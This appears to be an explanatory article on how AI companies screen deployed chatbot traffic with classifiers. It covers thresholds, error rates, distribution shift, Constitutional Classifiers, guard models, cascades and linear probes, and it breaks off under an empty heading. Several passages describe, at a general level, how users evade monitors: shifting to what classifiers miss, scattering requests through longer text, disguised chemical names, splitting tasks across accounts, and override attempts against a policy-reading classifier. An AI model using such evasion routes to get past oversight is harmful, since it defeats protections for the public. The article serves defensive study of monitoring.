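# Monitoring deployed AI outputs with classifiers when users adapt to evade them

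## What does it mean to monitor a deployed model's outputs with classifiers?

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, publish rules on what people may use them for. People have far more conversations with these models than staff could read, so the companies search the conversations with classifiers, which are programs that sort content into categories. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that cover images and audio as well as text, and human reviewers who work alongside them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper about Google's models, calls such monitors standard for frontier models, the most capable ones available.

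An *exchange* is a user's input and the model's output, along with any earlier turns that give them context. The *policy* is the set of written rules that define which outputs are violations. A *monitoring classifier* is an automated system that scores how likely each exchange is to violate the policy. The classifier uses only the text, so it can look for violations but not for the harm that may follow. A fraudulent email violates the policy even if nobody sends it, and a permitted answer may end up helping a criminal.

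According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also runs classifiers over the reasoning and actions of its GPT-6 Astra model to catch the model doing things nobody authorised. That is a separate problem from misuse, where the user tries to get around the rules.

### One exchange from answer to enforcement

Suppose a user asks for an email that appears to come from a bank and tells the recipient to confirm a password. The policy forbids this. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* notes that this training is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. Suppose the model writes the email anyway.

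The classifier now scores the exchange. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a second language model receives the request and the context so far and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Say the email scores 0.83. The company has set a *threshold*, say 0.7, and any exchange that scores above it receives a *flag*. The company can change the threshold without changing the classifier. A score of 0.83 can be read as an 83% chance of a violation only if someone has checked that about 83 in 100 exchanges with that score are violations.

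When a classifier flags an exchange, the system may block the answer. Anthropic does this only in a narrow set of cases and often prefers a milder measure. For example, when a classifier detects that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can steer the response by adding instructions to the system prompt (the standing text that the model receives along with the user's message). The system may also send the flagged exchange to a second classifier that takes more compute, an arrangement known as a cascade.

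Microsoft describes the later stages for Azure OpenAI, the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Classifiers assign a severity level to harmful prompts and outputs. Another system then scores the customer's pattern of use by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, and whether there are signs of intent, such as repeated jailbreak attempts (inputs designed to get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent). Microsoft says it might sample flagged exchanges for automated review by a language model, so some may never be reviewed. Authorised employees may review cases where the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms enough abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse can end the customer's access. Under a scheme like this, an account with a clean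 history might only have a flag logged for its first phishing email but could be closed by its fiftieth.

Enforcement also changes later exchanges. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. Some other traffic gets fewer checks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes exemptions from certain classifier actions for organisations the company has vetted, though monitoring continues. Microsoft lets eligible customers with confidential data opt out of human review, and warns that this may make detection less accurate.

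### Blocking and offline monitoring

A company can run a classifier while the model is answering, or afterwards on stored logs.

A classifier that blocks harmful output has very little time to act. Models usually display an answer as they write it, so the classifier has to judge unfinished text. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a classifier built for this and acknowledges that, whenever it catches a harmful response, the tokens between the start of the harmful part and the moment the classifier fires have already been released. An operator can hold back a short stretch of output before displaying it, but this adds some delay. How much the released text matters depends on its content. Half a phishing email is of little use, but a single figure in a technical answer could be the part the user wanted.

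A classifier used for blocking also has to run on every exchange in its scope. Classifiers that process text can add significant delay and computation, so developers have turned to cascades and to probes (small classifiers that read the monitored model's internal activations). Each mistaken block also interrupts someone's work. OpenAI warns that Astra's safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

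The need to limit compute and false alarms pushes a company towards smaller classifiers and higher thresholds, and so towards more misses. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections it adopted for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Part of the evidence comes from red-teamers, testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but they attacked earlier classifiers. The classifiers in production are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms, so Anthropic acknowledges that they may be less robust than the tests imply. At launch in May 2025, they covered only biological weapons.

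Offline monitoring can take hours or days, so it can use a larger model, wait for the conversation to finish, and compare it with others from the same account. Anthropic reports that this makes its offline monitors perform better than its real-time classifiers, though they cannot intervene right away and have to work within limits on data retention and privacy.

Waiting can also be cheaper. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes a project that labels hundreds of millions of sampled Bing Chat conversations a week. The labels cover things like topic and user satisfaction rather than violations, but the engineering is similar. Requests that Microsoft submitted in batches cost about half as much as ordinary ones and took at least 24 hours. Other savings reduced quality. When the team put ten conversations into a single prompt, 15 to 20 per cent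 of the topic labels changed, on average, between repeated runs. A company can probably tolerate that much variation in usage statistics, but labels this inconsistent would be a poor basis for closing accounts.

The two approaches also differ in how much of the conversation the classifier receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests some monitors on only the current message and others on the whole conversation so far. A blocking classifier can be given earlier turns, which takes more compute, but not later ones. This matters because intent often emerges slowly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which a harmful intention may be clear from the whole conversation but typically not from any single message.

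A weakness of offline monitoring is that the user has the answer before it is flagged. Whether that is too late depends on the kind of harm. Anthropic expects someone without expertise to need dozens of queries over weeks or months to get serious help with a weapon, so a flag that arrives a day late could still interrupt the project. The company says its protection is lower where a small amount of guidance is enough. The phishing email is one of these cases because the user can send it as soon as it appears.

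Offline monitoring also provides a check on the blocking classifier. Anthropic uses it to estimate how often users get past the real-time safeguards and how often those safeguards stop legitimate exchanges. These estimates depend on the offline classifier's accuracy and omit any violation that both classifiers miss.

### Counting the errors

The table gives invented counts for one million exchanges. "Harmless" stands for every exchange that does not violate the policy.

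| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 997,002 | 999,000 |
| Total | 2,798 | 997,202 | 1,000,000 |

- *Prevalence*, or the base rate, is the share of all exchanges that are violations: 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%.
- *Recall* is the share of violations that the classifier flags: 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The *miss rate* is one minus recall, here 20%.
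- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless exchanges that the classifier flags: 1,998 / 999,000, or 0.2%.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged exchanges that are violations: 800 / 2,798, or about 28.6%.

Recall is the probability that a violation is flagged, and precision is the probability that a flagged exchange is a violation. When violations are rare, precision can be low even if recall is high and the false positive rate is tiny. Lowering the classifier's threshold flags more violations but also more benign exchanges, so recall and the false positive rate rise together.

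At first, the operator knows only the totals in the bottom row of this table. If reviewers label the flagged exchanges correctly, it also learns the left-hand column, which is enough to calculate precision. The 200 missed violations are among the 997,202 unreviewed exchanges. To estimate recall, the operator needs an *audit sample* of exchanges that it draws at random with known probabilities and labels carefully, whether or not the classifier flagged them.

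### When the traffic changes

All these figures apply to one classifier on one body of traffic. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a company used to train or calibrate a classifier and the data the classifier now receives. Let *x* be the content of an exchange and *y* its correct label, violation or harmless. Their joint probability factors as either p(*y*) p(*x* | *y*) or p(*x*) p(*y* | *x*), and the standard kinds of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

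In the simplest case, only the mix of violations and harmless traffic changes. Statisticians call this change in p(*y*) label shift. Suppose the company closes a ring of fraudulent accounts and violations fall from 1,000 to 500 per million. The remaining violations look the same as before, so recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 0.2%, but precision drops to 400 / 2,399, or about 16.7%. A larger share of the flags reviewers see are false alarms, so they may wrongly conclude that the classifier has got worse.

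Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), while the correct label for any given text stays the same. For example, a company might launch its chatbot in Indonesia with a classifier trained mostly on English. A phishing email is a violation in either language, but the classifier may miss more of them in Indonesian, or flag more innocent messages. Which type of error is more common can also vary. *HaloGuard 2.0* reports that its English model misses more than it over-flags while its multilingual model does the opposite, and recommends a separate threshold for each.

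Finally, the policy or the meaning of a label can change, which alters p(*y* | *x*). This is usually called concept shift. Suppose a company that has allowed satirical speeches in the voice of real politicians forbids them before an election. Users keep making the same requests, but exchanges that the classifier was right not to flag last week now count as misses, and some of its training labels are wrong.

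Real traffic often changes in more than one of these ways at once. The classifier can change too, if it runs on a language model that the company replaces. Microsoft found that new model releases could alter its classifications even with the same prompts, so it compares each new model's output with a known baseline on a small sample. Some of the differences were improvements.

*Adversarial shift* is distribution shift that users cause by changing their behaviour to avoid flags. It can look like an ordinary change in the inputs, with people requesting the same phishing emails in a new form. But an ordinary shift, such as an influx of Indonesian users, happens for reasons unrelated to the classifier's weaknesses, so it could raise or lower recall. People who are trying to evade a classifier abandon what it catches and keep what gets through, which takes persistence but no great skill. This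 moves violating traffic towards the classifier's errors, so recall on last month's violations will tend to overstate recall on this month's. Fixing the classifier gives these users a reason to start searching for new ways around it.

Adversarial shift is also hard to see because it can produce almost the same flag counts as a real fall in violations. If evasion cut recall from 80% to 40% in the table's example, the classifier would flag 400 violations and 1,998 harmless exchanges. It flagged 400 and 1,999 when the company halved violations by closing the fraudulent accounts.

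Anthropic expects the effectiveness of its safeguards to change as attackers and defenders respond to each other. It lists adaptation as a limitation of its red-teaming results, because few systems had such classifiers at the time and jailbreakers would probably develop techniques suited to them. Defenders would also improve, and Anthropic does not firmly predict which side would gain more.

Monitoring a language model's outputs is much like filtering spam or detecting card fraud, in that the volume is enormous, offenders are few, and they notice what gets through. It is harder because users can vary their requests more. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement or a link, and a fraudster has to move money, which limits how far either can change. A request to a general-purpose model can take almost any wording, language or format, on any subject the policy covers. The same text may also be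 acceptable for one purpose and not for another (a company that trains staff to spot phishing needs examples of phishing). A user can even divide a task among several accounts so that each request looks harmless by itself, the kind of attack that *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* studies. Labels are scarcer than for spam or card fraud, where recipients report messages and cardholders dispute charges, because the person who receives a violating output usually asked for it and has little reason to report it.

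## How is a monitoring classifier trained?

Developers usually build a monitoring classifier by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people collect thousands of safe and unsafe examples and label them according to a policy. The classifier receives the labelled examples but not the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common. As a result, it tends to reproduce any gaps and mistakes in the training examples.

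Good examples are hard to find because violations are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, someone who labels 10,000 random exchanges will find about ten. One remedy is active learning, in which developers use the current classifier to choose what people should label next, such as exchanges that score close to the threshold. They can repeat the cycle of searching, labelling and retraining on live traffic. Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described this approach early on in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) credit that paper with identifying the role of active learning and data quality in training moderation systems. However, if the current classifier gives some type of violation a score near zero, labellers may never see those exchanges.

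### From rules to examples

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generate most of their examples with a language model. They start from a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted categories written in ordinary language.

Anthropic develops its general usage policy with outside specialists in areas such as terrorism and child safety, who help test it against difficult prompts. The constitution that Sharma and colleagues publish is much narrower and covers only chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted categories include harmless chemistry, such as the properties of household products, and subjects outside chemistry, both harmless ones such as gardening and harmful ones. The phishing email described earlier would count as harmless here because a different classifier is meant to catch it.

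The team then needs examples of each category. Ordinary models refuse to write many of the harmful ones, so the team uses a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse. This model writes requests for every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes accidental refusals, which would otherwise be labeled as harmful answers in the training data.

The team then augments the data by making altered copies of each example. They translate and paraphrase the text, change the system prompt, rewrite requests in the style of known jailbreaks, and combine these changes. Each copy keeps its label, since a forbidden request is still forbidden when translated into French, and the classifier learns to give less weight to wording and format. Using more types of alteration, more data, or a larger model generally made the classifiers more robust.

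Training on more attacks does not always help. For an early prototype, the team also had a model invent new jailbreaks from descriptions of known ones, and this improved performance. They left this data out of a later version because the supposedly benign examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels less clear.

The classifiers always trained on a fixed pool of benign text, but adding harmless examples generated from the constitution improved robustness by more than 40%. These examples probably help because of the limit on false alarms. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to stay within the limit, and a high threshold lets more attacks through.

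### Fitting the model

Sharma and colleagues train one classifier for users' inputs and another for the model's outputs. The input classifier receives the conversation inside a set of instructions and predicts the next words, which state whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier must judge unfinished answers, so they add a small layer that scores the answer after every token.

Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let *p*ₜ be the classifier's estimate, after *t* tokens, of the probability that *y* = 1. For an answer of *T* tokens, training minimises

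loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*ₜ), summed over *t* = 1, …, *T*.

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so the loss is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one. The next-token loss, the usual objective for training language models, limits how much fine-tuning changes the model, and λ sets its weight.

This formula labels even the polite opening of a harmful answer "harmful". The same opening could begin a harmless answer, so at that point the classifier can only estimate how likely the full answer is to be harmful. During training, the team gradually replaces the current score with the highest score so far. This matches deployment, where a single high score stops the answer and later text cannot undo it.

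The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen language models, instead tries to label the point where harm begins. Several models continue each unfinished answer. The team marks a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or borderline and a separate model judges the text so far to be unsafe. The team needs the second check because a model may continue innocent text in a harmful direction.

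The starting model matters too. Sharma and colleagues got better results from a model with no safety training than from one trained to be harmless. They suspect that safety training conflicts with a narrower policy, for example by teaching the model that all talk of explosives is dangerous.

### Setting the threshold

Developers can choose a threshold largely from harmless traffic. Suppose they have 10,000 harmless conversations and will accept false alarms on 0.5% of them. They rank the conversations by classifier score and put the threshold just below the fiftieth highest.

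Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of values for their two thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within their limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT logs, the classifiers could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to the false positive rate. The limit was 5% for WildChat's single-turn requests and also for a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

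Anthropic tested the first generation of the system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with classifiers built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The test used a large automated set of jailbreaks aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of Claude.ai traffic, and compute use rose by 23.7%. The second generation adds only roughly 1% to compute because it first screens traffic with a probe that needs little compute.

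The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.6%. It is also an average over all subjects, and the rate is higher for chemistry. On chemistry conversations from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% of requests in addition to the 3.6% that the model itself refused. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes.

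Human red-teamers tested a prototype, not the version with the low refusal rate. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it and did not find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most questions in a domain. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, far too much for a real product. Anthropic has since reported that a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak.

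### Disputed labels

Some wrong labels are simple mistakes that a second reader can correct. Others reflect real disagreement, as when two careful readers differ over whether a sample phishing email for staff training breaks the rules. More readers will not settle such a case if the policy is unclear about it.

Even a few labeling errors can distort a threshold. Suppose 30 of the 10,000 calibration conversations labeled harmless are in fact violations, and the classifier correctly gives them the highest scores. They use up 30 of the 50 permitted flags, so the threshold ends up higher than the developers intended and the classifier misses more violations.

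The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes how developers labelled a training set too large for people to check in full. The set has more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others by a vote among several Qwen models. On a set that people had labelled, the vote reached an F1 score above 0.9. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only when both are high. Voting removes errors that only one model makes, but models from the same family probably share some errors, which voting does not remove. The team later used models trained on half the data to correct labels in the other half, which raised average F1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

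The team added a third label, "controversial", for disputed cases. They had noticed that the mix of training examples affects where a classifier draws the line between safe and unsafe. For instance, doubling the share of safe examples made it more permissive. They used different mixes to train a strict and a loose classifier on half the data, ran both on the other half, and labeled an example controversial if the two disagreed. This method finds examples near the classifiers' boundary, which may not be the ones people would argue about.

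An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (the strict setting) or safe (the loose setting). On a set of examples that OpenAI released with its 2022 paper, the largest version of Qwen3Guard has an F1 of 68.8 in the strict setting and 81.3 in the loose one. On another benchmark, Aegis, the same model has an F1 of 91.4 in the strict setting and 76.0 in the loose one. The benchmarks label borderline content differently, so an F1 score partly measures how closely a classifier's policy matches the benchmark's.

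Qwen3Guard's headline average F1 of 90.0 on English prompts uses whichever setting scored better on each benchmark. With either setting held fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 in the same report for PolyGuard, an older classifier. An operator enforcing a policy cannot switch settings after seeing the correct answers. The choice hardly matters for model responses, where the average is 83.9 with the better setting for each benchmark and 83.6 with the strict setting throughout.

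A test can exclude the examples on which annotators disagree. To measure how quickly the streaming version of Qwen3Guard reacts, its developers asked people to mark the first sentence where an answer became unsafe or controversial, then discarded the answers on which they differed. The model's first flag fell in the marked sentence in nearly 86% of the 813 remaining answers. The figure would probably be lower on the discarded answers.

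### What synthetic examples miss

Generated examples cover only what whoever wrote the categories thought to include, in the style of the model that generated them. Real users paste in half a document with no question, or switch languages mid-sentence. Some have legitimate jobs that no list of harmless categories mentions. Translation only partly closes the gap between generated examples and real use. The Qwen team translated examples into 15 more languages and checked the quality, but a good Indonesian translation of an English request may still differ from what someone in Jakarta would type.

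Attackers are even harder to imitate. Sharma and colleagues tested their classifiers on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used alterations absent from the training data, which is a fair check that the classifiers had not just memorised specific tricks. But the same team assembled both the training and test sets, drawing on published jailbreaks and its own testing. Human red-teamers used different tactics from those in the literature. They succeeded mostly by rewording questions to sound innocent and by drawing out very long answers, which scored well with the automated grader even when they contained little useful detail.

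Real conversations help correct these gaps. Sharma and colleagues recommend including real traffic in evaluations, and found they could reduce false alarms by adding harmless categories for subjects that an earlier classifier had wrongly blocked. But they did not train on production conversations. External contractors supplied the benign pool, so its contents also depend on what people write when they are paid to.

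### Guard models and run-time policies

The chemical weapons classifier's developers trained it to enforce one narrow policy. Guard models, such as Qwen3Guard and Meta's Llama Guard series, are more general. They come with a fixed list of harms, and other companies can download them and use them as they are. Qwen3Guard's list includes violence, self-harm, personal data and copyright.

A third design takes the policy as an input, so the operator can change the rules by editing the text. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, in October 2025. The experiments in *CourtGuard* (2026) give the 20b model a detailed written policy, followed by a user's prompt and the answer to be judged. The model then writes out its reasoning and a verdict, in that order.

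These models need labels too. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. If the experts disagree about borderline content, the model also learns from that disagreement.

The table shows F1 scores on two public benchmarks. The scores for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), and the Qwen team measured the rest, including Meta's. ToxicChat consists of users' queries to an open-source chatbot.

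| Model | Source of the rules | OpenAI's 2022 set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Policy supplied at run time | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Policy supplied at run time | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | Fixed list of harms | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | Fixed list of harms | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed list of harms | 79.5 | 53.8 |
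| Llama Guard 4 12B | Fixed list of harms | 73.5 | 51.3 |

The comparison is rough because OpenAI tested its models on the 2022 set with its own internal policies, which are presumably close to those used to label the set, while the guard models had to apply lists written for other purposes. This put the guard models at a disadvantage, but it still gives a fair idea of what an operator gains by being able to supply the right policy.

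OpenAI also ran a harder internal test in which a model receives several policies at once and scores a point only if it applies all of them correctly. The 120b model did so 46.3% of the time, against 32.5% for the model it was built from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. A model's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than its score on this test. With five policies, a model that is right 86% of the time on each, independently, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

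Models released in 2026 combine features of these designs. *GLiGuard* (2026) takes its list of labels as part of the input but scores them all in a single pass, without generating text. *RealGuard* (2026) moves the reasoning into the model's internal states and uses a separate component to produce an explanation for auditors. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also generates explanations only on request. Its explanations come after the verdict and don't influence it, so reviewers should treat them as reconstructions.

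### Fixed or run-time?

The best argument for training a fixed policy into a classifier is that it can be more accurate on a hard, stable problem. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard. Sharma and colleagues compared their classifiers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model that they prompted to look for chemical weapons content. They tried instructions alone, asking it to reason first, and showing it 32 examples. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks than any of these versions, with fewer extra refusals and less compute. The comparison is dated because models like gpt-oss-safeguard are now trained specifically to apply policies.

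*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) finds that reasoning improves overall accuracy in safety detection but can lower recall at the threshold settings that matter most in use. A model that returns only a verdict also gives the operator no threshold to adjust.

A model that reads its policy at run time may also fail to follow it. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard can include language that does not reflect the policy supplied. The user's text could also contain instructions aimed at the classifier. In chat tests where a user's message tried to override the system's instructions, the 20b model kept following the system's instructions 51% of the time, compared with 64% for the model it was built from. OpenAI did not run these tests on classification, so they suggest a weakness but don't show how much it matters for monitoring.

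Run-time policies are most useful when the rules change or examples are scarce. After a change like the pre-election ban on satirical speeches, a fixed classifier keeps enforcing the old rule until someone labels new examples and retrains it. With a run-time model, the company can edit the policy the same day. OpenAI uses run-time policies when it launches products, starting with strict ones and adjusting them as it learns more about the risks. They also let a small company enforce rules that no guard model covers. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating.

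Synthetic data weakens this argument somewhat, because developers can edit a constitution and generate a new training set without collecting examples by hand. They still have to retrain and test the classifier after each change, but a run-time model has to process the policy and reason about it for every exchange. A company with heavy traffic and stable rules should therefore lean towards a fixed classifier, and one with light traffic and changing rules towards a run-time model.

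In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the relevant content, then has Safety Reasoner apply the detailed policy to only that content. Safety reasoning has still used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its recent launches.

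## How can every exchange be screened at a bearable cost?

Having a strong language model judge every exchange would cost far more than using one selectively, as OpenAI does. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* warns that a monitor as capable as the model it monitors could double the cost. Developers cut this cost mainly by sending the expensive classifier only a small share of the traffic and by reusing computation that the monitored model has already done.

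### The cost of a cascade

In the simplest cascade, a cheap classifier scores every exchange and passes those above a threshold to an expensive classifier, which makes the decision. Let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the costs of running the first and second classifiers on one exchange, and let *f* be the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates. Every exchange incurs *c*₁, and a share *f* also incurs *c*₂, so the average cost per exchange is

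*C* = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂.

This is cheaper than running the second classifier on everything as long as *f* is less than 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes the second generation of Anthropic's system, which uses a cascade of this kind. The first stage cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Setting *c*₂ to 1 gives *C* = 0.333 + 0.1 = 0.433, so the cascade costs about 43% as much as running the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounts for 77% of that cost, so escalating less would save little. Even if *f* fell to zero, the cost would only drop to 0.333, and any larger saving has to come from a cheaper first stage.

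The escalated share depends almost entirely on harmless traffic. If π is the prevalence of violations, *R*₁ the first stage's recall and *F*₁ its false positive rate, then

*f* = π*R*₁ + (1 − π)*F*₁.

If 0.1% of exchanges are violations, they add at most 0.1 percentage points to *f*. If the first stage escalates 10% of traffic, at least 99% of the escalated exchanges are harmless. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, omits violations from its cost calculations.

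A single classifier that blocked 10% of traffic would be unusable. In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage adds one run of the second classifier and perhaps a short delay, and the user still gets an answer if the second classifier clears the exchange. The first stage can therefore have a very low threshold. Sharma and colleagues set theirs low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red-teaming. They set the second stage's threshold much higher, so that on its own it would flag only 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

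### What the first stage misses

If the first stage clears a violation, the second stage never receives it. The recall of the whole cascade is

*R* = *R*₁ × *R*₂,

where *R*₂ is the share of escalated violations that the second stage flags. *R*₂ is at most 1, so *R* cannot exceed *R*₁, however good the second classifier is.

Suppose there are 1,000 violations. The first stage would flag 950 of them, and the second stage would flag 900 if it received them all. If the second stage would also miss all 50 that the first stage misses, the cascade flags 900. If the two stages miss entirely different violations, it flags 850. Adding a first stage can therefore make the system miss up to 50 violations that the second stage would have flagged alone, depending on how much the two stages' misses overlap.

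When two classifiers make different errors, requiring both to flag an exchange reduces false alarms on harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone. They think the weaker model removed many of the stronger one's false alarms and few of its correct flags. But they measured this on a fixed set of examples. An attacker can concentrate on evading the weaker classifier, so a first stage that loses very little recall on test data could lose much more under attack.

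The first stage can check an exchange's topic instead of looking for violations. Sharma and colleagues point out that the fast classifier in OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor determines only whether the content is related to biology, while Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts directly.

Topic is usually easier to judge than harm. A dangerous request presented as biology homework is still about biology, so a topic classifier may catch it where a harm classifier would not. But the topic classifier also escalates every real biology homework question, and the share of traffic it escalates can't fall much below the topic's share without reducing recall. The operator also needs a separate topic filter for each area it monitors. A user who disguises the subject could still get past the filter.

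### Reading the output with its input

Disguised language also led Anthropic to change what its classifiers read. In later tests of the first-generation system, attackers got past the input classifier by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, and past the output classifier by having the model answer in disguised terms, such as innocuous names for dangerous chemicals.

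Some outputs can't be judged without the request that produced them. A message asking someone to confirm their account details could be ordinary customer service, but it is plainly phishing if the user asked the model to imitate the recipient's bank.

Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, with the whole conversation as context each time. Caching avoids reprocessing the prompt for every batch. The team found that their standard input classifier could do this without special training.

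The exchange classifier more than halved the rate at which red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities, but it cost about 50% more than the old pair of input and output classifiers. The old output classifier was a smaller model, while the new classifier used Claude 3.5 Haiku to read both inputs and outputs.

The cascade more than offset this expense, since it cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. But a newer second-stage model and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the cost by a factor of three before the team added a first stage, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The formula above predicts 2.3 (1 / 0.433), which is probably a slight overestimate caused by the rounded inputs of "a third" and "10%".

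### How a linear probe works

A separate classifier has to process the whole exchange from the beginning, even though the monitored model has just done so. A linear probe instead reuses the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes each token. Activations carry information about the text so far, which the model uses to predict the next token and the probe uses to estimate whether the exchange is harmful.

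Let *ψ*ₜ be the activations at token *t*, with the lists from all layers joined into one. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *ψ*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The sum *z*ₜ is called a logit, and the second formula, the logistic function, turns it into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives about 0.95, and a logit of −3 gives about 0.05.

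Running the probe takes very little computation. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, for which the probe has about 188,000 weights and needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

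A probe that scores every token has many chances to make a mistake, and one high score could stop an answer. The team therefore averages the logits over a sliding window of the last *M* tokens during training, with *M* = 16:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / *M*, where *m* = *M*.

Suppose one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −4. The single token would score above 0.999 on its own, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives a score of about 0.04. Several tokens in a row have to look harmful before the score rises. In deployment, the team uses an exponential moving average, which combines each new logit with the previous average. The system then stores only one number between tokens, instead of the last 16 logits that a sliding window would need.

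The probe's training labels apply to whole exchanges, so ordinary training would push it towards a score of 0.5 for any opening that harmful and harmless answers share. Sharma and colleagues deal with this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most harmful:

loss = Σ *u*ₜ × BCE(*y*, *p̄*ₜ)

*u*ₜ = e^(*z̄*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ e^(*z̄*ₛ/*τ*)

Here *p̄*ₜ is the score from the averaged logit, *y* is the label for the whole exchange, and the lower sum runs over all scored positions *s*, so the weights *u*ₜ add up to 1. The temperature *τ*, which the team sets to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A very large *τ* would weight all tokens equally.

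For example, if an answer has three scored positions with averaged logits of −3, −3 and 3, the last position gets more than 99% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average over the three positions.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the weighting above |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the answer is harmful, a low score at the start and a high score at the end are correct, and the weighted loss hardly penalises them. If the answer is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the penalty is almost three times as large as with equal weights. This weighting fits deployment, where one false alarm blocks the rest of the answer.

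The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. When the probe used all layers, the attack success rate was about 1.4%. Using fewer layers raised the rate, as did removing the averaging or the weighted loss. The probe beat the small external classifier previously used as the cascade's first stage and almost matched the larger second-stage classifier. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would be a problem if it blocked answers by itself but matters less in a first stage.

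### Combining the probe with a classifier

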